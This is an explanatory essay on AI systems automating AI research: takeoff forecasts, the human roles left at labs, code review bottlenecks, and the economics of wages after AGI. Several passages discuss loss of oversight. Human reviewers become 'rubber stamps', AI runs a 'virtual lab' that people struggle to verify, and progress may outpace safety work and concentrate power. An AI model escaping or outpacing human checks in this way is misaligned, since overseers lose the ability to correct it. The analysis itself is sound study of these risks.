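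The calculation leaves out a possible jump when automated researchers first start work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to run them all, and the researchers would need other chips for their experiments. Still, the laboratories now employ only thousands of researchers, so even a small fraction of this workforce could produce a large initial speed-up.

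### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known description of a very fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. As Field and colleagues summarise it, AI can do research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027, then learns to pursue open-ended research by itself with thousands of chips, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. It goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within the year.

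By the summer of 2026, the authors had moved their forecasts to later dates. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Their calculation depends on METR being right about Anthropic, and it is no evidence that the rest of the scenario, including the jump to superintelligence, will come true.

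Their new forecasts still imply a short takeoff. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will also be better than top experts at virtually every task by the end of that year. One of their methods uses a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but that result assumes software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is disputed.

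### The case for a takeoff over many years

The strongest evidence for a slower takeoff is the length of a training run, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more. In their calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Laboratories would therefore have to achieve most of these gains without training a new model from scratch each time. They might keep improving one model through post-training, or make training much faster, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

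According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. This suggests that the intervals between new models can be fairly short. But METR's findings don't establish that each model helped to build the next, so they don't show how long a full round of self-improvement takes.

Progress may also speed up gradually if AI takes over research a few tasks at a time, in which case the last step to full automation would make less difference. One company researcher in the survey expected this and objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will one day suddenly start. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with people still involved throughout, fits gradual acceleration and the start of a fast takeoff equally well.

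Research needs chips and data as well as labour, so each further doubling of its pace takes more than double the research labour unless the supply of chips and data also grows faster. Linch (2026) observes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time.

The equations behind the fast forecasts may not hold when progress is that fast. Economists have tested them against fields that grow by a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, while an intelligence explosion would involve double-digit growth or far more. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence, however large the workforce is.

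People could also choose a slower takeoff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown of frontier development, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Donald Trump and Nvidia head Jensen Huang did not support the call. Lifland and colleagues don't account for such a slowdown in their forecast dates, but they argue that the industry should stop or slow frontier development because a superhuman AI researcher may be so close.

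## What would be left for people to do in AI development?

Until AI can build its successor unaided, people will do the work that AI does badly and the work that their employers don't want AI to do. The first kind has been shrinking for several years. The second depends more on what companies and governments decide than on what models can do.

### From carrying out tasks to choosing them

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior employees choose the goals, such as what a team should build next quarter. Someone also has to judge the results at every level.

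Claude already does most of the specified tasks. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of its staff think it roughly is now. People still step in on longer jobs. OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks they completed, and *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Hyperdimensional essay on automated research, identifies multi-day experiments as a weak point. If models keep becoming reliable over longer periods, they would take over most of this work.

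Claude also chooses the method in much of Anthropic's engineering. Over the past year, staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from it less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Letting Claude choose works well when success is obvious, such as when a job stops crashing. Success is harder to recognise in research, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned good ideas too quickly. People will probably keep choosing research methods until models get better at judging whether an idea is working.

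People still choose nearly all the goals. Anthropic says that Claude remains far behind people at choosing them in both engineering and research. Even in Anthropic's most autonomous published experiment, in which agents worked out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Before letting a model choose goals, a laboratory would want evidence that the model's proposed projects turn out at least as well as those its researchers propose. That evidence would be slow and expensive to collect, because someone would have to run the projects.

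People and AI share the work of judging results. Programs check whether code passes its tests, and Claude reviews code and grades other instances of itself, but people decide which findings to trust and which methods to use in a large training run. An AI judge could take over more of these decisions if its verdicts on small experiments reliably predicted the results of large runs. Testing this would require comparing its verdicts with real outcomes, not just with another model's verdicts.

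The boundary between a goal and a task depends on a person's position in the organisation. A laboratory's leaders may want a model that is better at programming. The team given this goal then has to decide whether to improve the training data or the practice tasks. If the team chooses data, someone has to decide which data to collect and how to filter it. AI could take over these decisions gradually, starting with the most detailed. At each stage people would still choose the goals, but they would have fewer to choose, and each would cover more work.

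The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A person still writes the prompt when Claude "leads", so people would still choose the goals at that stage. Nearly full automation would take most of that choice away from them.

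### A researcher's day in three futures

Anthropic describes three ways AI development could go from here. Its descriptions suggest what a working day would involve in each, though they don't spell it out.

In the first, progress stalls. More computing power and data might not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, or chips and electricity might run short. Researchers would then work much as they do in 2026, giving agents several experiments in the morning, then reading the results and fixing whatever had gone wrong in the afternoon. If judgement were the obstacle, human ideas would become more valuable, because overcoming it would take something like a replacement for the Transformer. If chips were short, researchers would probably spend more of the day deciding which experiments to drop.

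Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving on the same curve. This is reasonable evidence about coding but weaker evidence about judgement, which Anthropic has only begun to measure. Growth that will eventually level off can also look exponential beforehand.

In the second future, AI does most of the research while people set its direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading this way, and that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people, with between about half a minute and five minutes of an eight-hour day to spend on each person's share.

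Nobody could supervise such a team by reading everything it produced. A researcher would spend the day choosing among proposals and looking closely at a few results, and would rely on automated checks for the rest. Building those checks would be a large part of the job. Anthropic's staff already face some of this, because working with capable models has produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and turning down good proposals also takes time.

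In the third future, AI systems design and train their successors, and the speed of progress depends on the supply of computing power. Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab" that AI runs. A person might spend the day testing a new model independently, investigating an odd result and deciding whether the next training run should start. Few of them would do research as it is done today. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* compares them to drivers whose car has taught itself to fly and built them a joystick. The drivers could tell the public how the car flies, though they would not have designed it.

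The second future could turn into the third gradually, as people approve more of the models' proposals and make fewer of their own. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, says he expects a similarly gradual change in programming, with computers writing all the code in more and more places.

### Does AI need research taste?

Anthropic takes seriously the objection that the work people still do is the work that matters most. If models can't tell which problems are worth solving, they may be excellent assistants but unable to drive progress by themselves.

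Some evidence supports this objection. Researchers have tried for years to get models to train and improve new ones, and Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that this has produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement*, models often fail completely to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. A brilliant researcher may spend months refining an idea, winning colleagues over and persuading managers to provide the computing power to test it.

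Present training methods may also be badly suited to teaching models to choose research directions. A model can attempt thousands of programming problems and get a score for each within minutes. A choice of research direction gives one result, perhaps after a year, and nobody learns what would have happened if the laboratory had chosen differently. Human researchers face the same shortage of feedback, yet some develop good taste, so the skill can evidently be learned from little data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's architectures and training methods can produce it.

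Anthropic's main reply is that most progress comes from routine scaling and repair. It adds that ideas as important as the Transformer, or mixture-of-experts models (in which only part of the network works on each input), arrive years apart. Routine work probably takes up most of researchers' time, but that doesn't show how much of the progress comes from it. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gains they could explain to two changes, one of which was the switch to the Transformer. Their reconstruction is uncertain, but it suggests that rare ideas can contribute most of the gains even if researchers spend little of their time on them.

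Other evidence supports Anthropic's view. According to Hyperdimensional, Dario Amodei has said that algorithmic improvements made by people let a laboratory get about four times as much from the same computing power each year. These gains come from many small and medium-sized changes to architectures, datasets and software. If that is right, AI could speed up progress a great deal without having any original ideas.

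The essay describes a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to current methods and 200 explore new ones. Automation would give the 800 far more time to search. In the best case, ten times as many researchers would find ten times the yearly gains. If people had already been finding most of the available improvements, the gains might only double or rise by a fifth. At worst, AI would find the same improvements sooner and then run out. The 200 could test their ideas much faster, but their gains would depend on how good the ideas were.

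Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste. Choosing a direction takes up less than a tenth of the work. If it took 5 per cent of a researcher's time and Claude did the rest, that researcher could direct 20 times as many projects.

This large gain happens only once. When researchers spend all their time choosing directions, a better assistant can't free any more of it. Further growth has to come from AI doing some of the choosing or making each project worth more. The calculation also assumes that a researcher has 20 times as many ideas worth testing and that the laboratory has enough chips to test them. So the argument supports faster progress more strongly than compounding progress.

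A researcher with hundreds of agents can make up for some lack of research taste by running many cheap experiments and keeping the few ideas that work. This helps much less when an idea's value becomes clear only in a frontier-sized training run, because those runs are so expensive that a laboratory can afford very few mistakes.

Anthropic's most optimistic suggestion is that models will eventually acquire taste, as they have other skills they once lacked. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles and showing theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Models learned to do these things after critics had doubted it. But the list contains only skills that models eventually acquired, so it can't show how often such predictions come true. Explaining jokes may also be easier to learn than taste, because there are plenty of written examples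 and a reader can tell almost at once whether an explanation works.

The best direct evidence is Anthropic's test of how well models choose the next step in a research project. Newer models improved on a researcher's poor choices more often than older models did, but they seldom improved on good ones. A person had already chosen to begin each project, so the test shows progress in steering projects but gives little evidence of whether models can judge which ones are worth starting. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that companies are now much closer to getting big leaps from AI. He pointed to Anthropic's charts of Claude's share of research work, but those charts would look the same if all of Claude's work were routine.

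A laboratory could test taste more directly by asking researchers and models to rank a list of proposed projects, funding some from different parts of both rankings, and checking a year later whose favourites had done best. Records of past work might give a quicker, rougher answer. According to thezvi's account, METR had access to data at Anthropic that linked progress to particular staff members. Such data could show whether a few people's choices explain most of the gains.

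Until someone runs a test like this, the case that AI without good research taste can speed up research is much stronger than the case that it can replace the people who have that taste. METR's findings at Anthropic, as McCandlish summarised them, fit this view, although The Indian Express reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

### Reading eight times as much code

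If people stop writing code, many of them will review it instead. Anthropic has found that human review is already a bottleneck as more code moves through the company.

Suppose each engineer on a team used to spend four hours writing 100 lines of code, one hour reviewing 100 lines written by a colleague, and the rest of an eight-hour day on meetings and planning. With the help of agents, each engineer now produces 800 lines a day, so each has 800 lines to review.

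| What the engineer does | Lines read a day | Reading time | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents: reads everything | 100 | 1 hour | 36 seconds |
| Reads everything in the same hour | 800 | 1 hour | 4.5 seconds |
| Reads everything as carefully as before | 800 | 8 hours | 36 seconds |
| Adds all the time once spent writing | 500 | 5 hours | 36 seconds |

Even if the engineer gave up writing and used the time to read, 300 lines a day would go unread, and an automated reviewer would have to clear them without human help. If the engineer went back to one hour of reading, the reviewer would have to clear 700.

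Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warned in Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. The engineer in the example who spends 4.5 seconds on each line is in this position. The company's records would still show that a person had approved every change.

Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This was a hard test, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But catching a third is not enough to offset an eightfold rise in code output. If the new code had as many bugs per line and people somehow reviewed it as well as before, eight times as many bugs would reach users, and removing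 a third would still leave more than five times as many. The real increase may be much smaller, because a lot of the extra code is for low-stakes tools and Claude's code has been getting better.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample. In the example, an engineer with one hour can carefully read an eighth of the code. The engineer would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that an agent repeated in ten unrelated places, but only a 12.5 per cent chance of seeing one that occurred once. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover an agent's bad habits, but it will probably miss a single serious flaw. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on the most dangerous parts of the system, such as code that controls access to model weights, and to write tests for the rest.

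Cao suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. This would measure the quality of review better than a count of approvals. A laboratory could collect the data without waiting for accidents by planting harmless faults and timing how long people take to find them.

The volume of code is also growing outside Anthropic. Developers saved about one billion sets of changes on GitHub in 2025, according to Anthropic, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, enough to exceed the 2025 total every four weeks.

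### What Anthropic's staff say about the change

Some of the employees Anthropic quotes are enthusiastic. One says that people now have the ideas while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. Another gave Claude a task that took it a day or two with very little help, and said they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced the same results. A third thinks people are still better at seeing beyond the immediate task.

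Others describe losses. One writes that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans". Asking a colleague for help with a script created a small debt and made the two people more aware of each other's work. Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but each request is one fewer reason to talk to a colleague. Attendance at some OpenAI teams' office hours has fallen, which suggests that the same thing may be happening there, although people may just have been glad to get an answer sooner.

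Another employee finds it hard to believe that anything they do matters on days when everything works, because the automated systems are better and faster than the employee will ever be. When everything breaks, they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

That last remark describes a practical problem as well as an unpleasant feeling. People learn how a system behaves partly by building and repairing it. If they only direct the work, they may lose the knowledge they need to judge it, just as the amount of work to judge increases. Casual conversations between colleagues also spread knowledge about what each team has changed and why.

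Anthropic selected these quotations from internal discussions, so they don't show how common each view is. Including the unhappy ones makes the collection more credible, since a company has little reason to invent complaints about its own product.

### Are the laboratories still hiring?

Cunningham and colleagues counted the rapid growth in the leading laboratories' staff among the inputs to AI progress. That growth would be unlikely if AI had already made researchers unnecessary. But total headcount doesn't show which jobs are growing, and NDTV reports that entry-level technical hiring at Anthropic is slowing.

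At the other end of the scale, laboratories have competed fiercely for a few people. Hyperdimensional's essay describes pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as routine for the most sought-after staff. A company might pay this much because one good research decision can affect how it uses billions of dollars' worth of chips. It might also be paying for knowledge of a rival's methods, so the high pay is only indirect evidence of the value of taste.

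Both trends make sense if AI has taken over the specified tasks that beginners used to do. When projects take less effort to carry out, a person who chooses good ones can get more done and is worth more to the company. But if the number of chips is fixed, the company may need only a few such people, because each can direct enough experiments to use a large share of the chips. Automation could therefore increase the demand for good researchers at first and reduce it later.

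Fewer beginners could also eventually mean fewer experienced researchers. In the career that Anthropic describes, employees start by carrying out other people's tasks, then choose methods, and later choose goals. If new researchers never did the early work, laboratories would have to find another way to teach judgement. This matters a great deal unless AI takes over the choice of goals within a few years.

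### Jobs that depend on skill and jobs that depend on authority

O'Connell compares programming to chess. People once played better than computers, then teams of people and computers were briefly the strongest players, and then computers became so good that people had nothing to add. If AI research follows this pattern, the partnership between researchers and agents may not last long. The comparison is less convincing for choosing goals, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a laboratory has to decide what it is trying to achieve.

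It also applies only to jobs that people keep because they do them better than a model. A company has no reason to pay someone to debug code or choose a training schedule once a model does it better at a lower cost. Other jobs exist because someone has to make a decision on the organisation's behalf and answer for it. Someone would still have to approve a release or tell investors about a risk, even if a model gave better advice than any executive.

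Dividing computing power among projects requires both predicting which will produce the best model and settling disputes between teams. An AI system might eventually make those predictions better than a committee. But if chips remain scarce, some teams won't get the resources they asked for, and Hyperdimensional expects the decision to remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which is much harder to automate than coding. Even if managers consulted a model's ranking of the projects, they would still have to settle the dispute. They might also disagree about whether to aim for a more profitable product or a safer one, which a forecast of research results can't resolve.

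Code review also requires both skill and authority. A reviewer needs skill to find mistakes and authority to approve the change. As agents write and check more of the code, AI can take over finding mistakes while a person's name stays on the approval.

McCandlish's defence of the cuts to METR's report is an example of a person answering for a decision. A model could have marked every passage that might help a competitor. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he calls the choice a trade-off and says he thinks Anthropic "made the right call" but is still weighing the pros and cons. Critics can direct their objections to him and to the company.

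Such jobs could survive full automation of the research, but they would employ far fewer people than AI R&D does now. They would slow development only if the people doing them took time to investigate before approving anything. An executive can approve a training run without understanding it, but such an approval doesn't make the run safer. It just determines who takes the blame if something goes wrong.

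## Would the main result be that people are freed from work?

Some writers expect the people AI replaces, at the laboratories and elsewhere, to be free for more interesting work or for leisure. A less hopeful view is that AI would soon be able to do the more interesting work too, and that the lasting effects would be faster progress and a change in who holds power.

### More interesting work, or more leisure

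Anthropic thinks its staff are already moving from doing the work to directing it, and expects the same elsewhere. It argues that even if models stopped improving, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee would "sit atop a pyramid of agents".

The consultancy Deloitte expects demand to grow as AI makes things cheaper. Cheaper computing helped create new industries and did not eliminate jobs in the technology sector. Deloitte also repeats Dario Amodei's observation that radiologists have kept their jobs although AI has become very good at reading scans. Radiologists also explain the results to patients and plan their care.

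The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) writes that human-like AI could bring unprecedented wealth and more free time, though he also sees serious dangers. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), Amodei argues that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and enjoy many activities that produce no economic value.

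People can move up only if they remain useful at something, but they can have leisure without a job as long as they have enough to live on.

### The argument that the freedom would not last

1. An AI system that can build a better one unaided can do the work of its developers.
2. The better system can do that work better still.
3. When people move up to harder work, a later model will be able to do that too.
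4. The period in which automation frees people for better jobs is therefore temporary.
5. The larger and more lasting effects are how fast AI advances, who holds the resulting power, and whether people can still correct mistakes.

This version is a reconstruction from several writers. The opening steps follow Good, who reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work. Amodei has argued that AI can follow people into new jobs. According to Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei thinks the new jobs that would normally appear are cognitive work that AI is also well placed to do. Ojha summarizes AI as "a general labor substitute". The reconstruction adds the conclusion that the freedom is temporary.

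Several writers support the claim that other effects would be larger. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Models might also improve so much between releases that nobody could learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026) calls speed "the boring risk" and puts more weight on the risk that errors pass from one system to its successors.

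### Could AI follow people into harder work?

A system could build a better one without having all its developers' skills. If it made up for poor research taste by running many cheap experiments, its success would not prove that it could choose good projects. Its successor might also be more capable overall but no better at choosing projects. The first steps of the argument therefore hold only if "the work of its developers" means producing the next model, whatever the method or cost.

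AI development is also a small part of all human work. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* argues that an automated AI developer can build systems to do the other jobs. But today's methods need a lot of data from each field, and collecting it could take a long time. The AI might also need help from people in each field, who could stall to protect their jobs, whereas AI researchers already work hard to automate their own.

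Earlier waves of automation moved people into jobs that machines could not do, and for two centuries there were enough of these jobs to keep most people employed. This history is a good reason to distrust predictions of mass unemployment, but it involved machines that could each do only a narrow range of tasks.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models human work as many small tasks of varying complexity, with technology automating more complex ones over time. If there are always enough harder tasks, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and AI reaches it, wages collapse.

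A human brain is finite, so there is probably a limit to the difficulty of the work people can do. This supports the claim that some later model could do the work people move up to, provided progress continues for long enough. It doesn't show when that would happen, and people could spend a whole career on work that AI takes forty years to reach. But if learning a new occupation took three years and AI could do it after two, moving up would fail because AI could do the work before people finished training.

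### Why employers might still hire people

People may still do some jobs that AI is able to do. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that the AI would still benefit from trading with us, because time it spends on one task is time it cannot spend on another. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists have used since David Ricardo to explain why a country that is better at making everything still gains from trade.

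Suppose an AI system running on one chip can check 10 contracts an hour, while a person can check 5. The chip could instead do research worth $50 an hour. Checking 5 contracts would take the chip half an hour, in which it could have done $25 worth of research. A law firm would therefore rather hire the person at any wage below $25 an hour, even though the AI works twice as fast.

The same calculation shows the most the person can earn. If the person asked for $30, the firm would rent the chip. The limit falls as chip time gets cheaper.

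| Price of an hour on the chip | Cost of having AI check 5 contracts | Highest hourly wage for the person |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $10 | $5 | $5 |
| $2 | $1 | $1 |

In every row, the person has the same comparative advantage and could have a full-time job. Comparative advantage explains why someone might hire the person, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

Better software can also lower the limit. If the AI learned to check 20 contracts an hour, 5 contracts would take it 15 minutes, and the limit would fall to $12.50 at the original chip price. Genewein and colleagues assume that each year the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. If both trends applied to this job and nothing else changed, the limit would fall from $25 to about $5.60 after one year and $1.20 after two.

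But the value of an hour on the chip would probably change too. If the AI also became twice as good at research, and the price of research stayed the same, that hour would be worth $100. A quarter of an hour would then cost $25, exactly as before. If AI improved at everything at the same rate, the wage limit would not change. It falls when AI improves faster at a person's job than at other valuable work.

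### Restrepo's economy after AGI

The most careful version of this argument comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the long run, the wage of a person whose work AI also does is

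wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the person's work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an enormous rise in its price. He suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as possible examples. Supplementary work is useful but not essential to growth, and might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

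Restrepo shows that AI would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Suppose AI did all the research and people did all the food production. Research could expand with the supply of chips, but food production could not, so another chip would eventually be worth more in food production than in research.

People may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Fortune (2026) summarises this as most human jobs not being important enough to automate. But these workers earn less than the compute limit, because if they earned more, it would pay to automate their jobs. In the contract example, if customers would pay only $10 an hour for the checking and the chip would cost $25, the person would keep the job at $10.

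Restrepo doesn't expect wages to fall to zero. As compute spreads through the economy, its price in terms of goods settles at a positive level, because more compute produces proportionally more of everything. He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise some workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and produce what they used to.

This works only if skill and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem and replies that the sum of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources too. But some people own a great deal of land and many own none, so a tenant could end up worse off even if the total rose.

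Wages would also become a tiny share of income. If an economy's output rose from 100 to 10,000 while total wages rose from 60 to 90, workers would earn 50 per cent more, but their share of income would fall from 60 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Nearly all the rest would go to the owners of compute.

Labour's share of income might take a while to fall, going by Restrepo's numbers. In his model, that share cannot exceed human brains' share of all the computing that people and machines can do. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for one brain, so 8 billion brains would have roughly 10^26 to 10^28. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22. If that capacity grew 3.3-fold each year from 2025, it would match the brains' total between about 2033 and 2036. Labour's share could fall much sooner if AI needed far less computing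 than a brain to do the same job, as it already does for arithmetic.

### When wages fall and when they rise

Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a simpler model:

output = A × F(K, L + M)

Here A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers, and M is machines that can do anything a worker can. Workers and machines are interchangeable, so the model adds them together. Korinek concludes that as machines accumulate, the value of labour will fall, and wages with it.

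Whether they do depends on what else accumulates. In the following illustration, A is 1 and output is the square root of K × (L + M).

| Ordinary capital | Workers | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

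With 300 machines and no new buildings or equipment, output doubles but wages halve. If buildings and equipment also grow fourfold, wages return to their old level. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and warn that if automation outpaces accumulation, wages could fall well before AI can do everything. Workers' share of output falls in either case.

AI can reduce labour's share of income without reducing pay, though much writing on AI and jobs treats the two as the same. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) finds that AI raises people's wages if it complements their work, and lowers their wages relative to AI's if it replaces their work. In the basic model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when that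 elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the exponent on physical capital. If α were one third, the threshold for lower wages would be 3, so with an elasticity of 2, more AI would raise pay while reducing labour's share.

Some predictions of zero wages rest on weaker reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) says human wages go to zero once AI has fully replaced human labour. But its wage formula treats people and AI as complements, so if the amount of AI labour is fixed, each remaining worker earns more as fewer people work. Workers' total pay does go to zero, but only because nobody is working.

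### Work that only people can do

If AI makes most things cheap, the work it cannot do should become more valuable. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need nurses and could afford to pay them more. In Restrepo's model, people who do essential work that AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium.

Workers lose the premium when AI learns the last task they can do, and their wages drop to the compute limit. How painful this is depends on what has been holding automation back. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, it takes over gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful and only the method is missing, a discovery can cut wages almost overnight. Recursive self-improvement could lead to either situation, by producing new abilities faster than factories can produce chips or by making AI so efficient that chips are no longer scarce.

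Physical work may take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can take far more computing than mathematics. If an essential physical task needs enough compute and the supply of compute is limited, people can keep doing it indefinitely and labour keeps a share of income. Anthropic is less confident that robots will lag, and expects them to follow soon after recursive self-improvement in software.

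People may also prefer to deal with other people. Deloitte argues that doctors, lawyers and waiters judge moods, persuade and encourage, and that customers might not want a machine to replace them even if it was technically better. Scientific American disputes this for doctors and psychologists, arguing that AI could monitor and advise patients constantly while their friends and family provided the human touch for free.

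Restrepo asks whether a parent would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. Most would not, but in diagnosis the result matters more than human company. The example is less persuasive for a funeral or a football match. If customers insisted on a person at any price, no amount of compute could replace the worker, and the wage limit would not apply.

Jobs such as cutting hair and performing concerts could support many people only if the owners of AI systems spent much of their income on these services. Workers who sold the services only to each other would have no way to pay for what the AI systems produced.

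### A fast laboratory in a slow world

The models of Restrepo and Korinek assume AI that can do everything, but recursive self-improvement might speed up only AI research and similar work. In that case, full automation of AI R&D would put AI researchers out of work long before it affected nurses or electricians, and most people would be neither freed from work nor replaced. Cunningham and colleagues note that two recent reviews of the economics of transformative AI, by Trammell and Korinek and by Charles Jones, largely set aside the possibility that the speedup would be this narrow.

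Many things would still take time even if AI became good at everything. Anthropic's examples are learning what a drug does over decades of use, holding elections on the dates a constitution sets, and turning a stranger into an old friend. Factories also take time to build. These delays would protect many jobs for years, and they are a good reason to doubt that automating AI research would quickly end work.

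Ojha writes in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that the problem is the mismatch between the laboratory, which can move at the speed of computers, and the world, which moves at human speed. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law and AI progress speeds up tenfold, the law arrives after what would once have been thirty years of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect rapid change to hurt workers more than gradual change. They compare it with the "China shock", the sudden growth of Chinese imports, which some economists think did more harm to workers because it came quickly. Even if wages eventually recovered, a 55-year-old who lost a career might not work long enough to benefit.

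### Not needed, or free?

Automation alone can make workers unnecessary, but whether it frees them from having to work depends on who owns the machines and what happens to the income. If two translators lose their jobs to the same AI system, one may be free because they can live on dividends from shares in chip companies, while the other has rent to pay and no savings.

Korinek proposes giving a "small sliver" of the growing output to workers whose labour has lost value. The illustration of his model shows why the share could be small. With 300 machines and no new capital, restoring workers' original income would take 12.5 per cent of output. With 9,900 machines, wages are far lower, but output is so much larger that 4.5 per cent would be enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei has called for redistribution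 through progressive taxation and argued that billionaires should support it.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Both could pay people the same amount, but a government can cut a benefit in its next budget, while a person's ownership share in the compute is usually harder to take away. A national scheme of either kind might also do nothing for people in countries with few data centres.

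The money would probably be easier to find than the political support. Brynjolfsson warns that people who depended on payments from an automated economy would be in a weak position to stop a change that left them with little or nothing. Their incomes would depend on whoever controlled the technology.

Restrepo's title points to the same weakness, although he uses it to discuss meaning. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Amodei's reply about meaning is reasonable, since plenty of people enjoy gardening without believing that the economy depends on it, but it doesn't address power. Workers can bargain because strikes cost employers money, and a strike would achieve nothing if employers no longer needed their work.

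A company or government that needed few workers would also have less reason to keep people on its side. Anthropic says that if a small organisation could do the work of 100,000 people, it might use that ability to watch a whole population or to manipulate each person individually. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to take over institutions. They also expect that under self-sustaining acceleration, one AI developer's small technical lead over another could become a very large difference in power.

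In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the institutions to handle it. His company is among those that would hold this power, which is a reason to examine his remedies closely but does not make the warning wrong.

### What remains true if progress never speeds up

If AI can do a job, the price of the necessary compute limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. This limit doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because it applies whether the AI took two years or forty to develop. People will still need an income when employers stop needing them, so ownership matters however quickly AI develops.

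Growth could also be rapid without an intelligence explosion, as Trammell and Korinek found for automated production. Restrepo adds automated science, using a version of Charles Jones's equation for research. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

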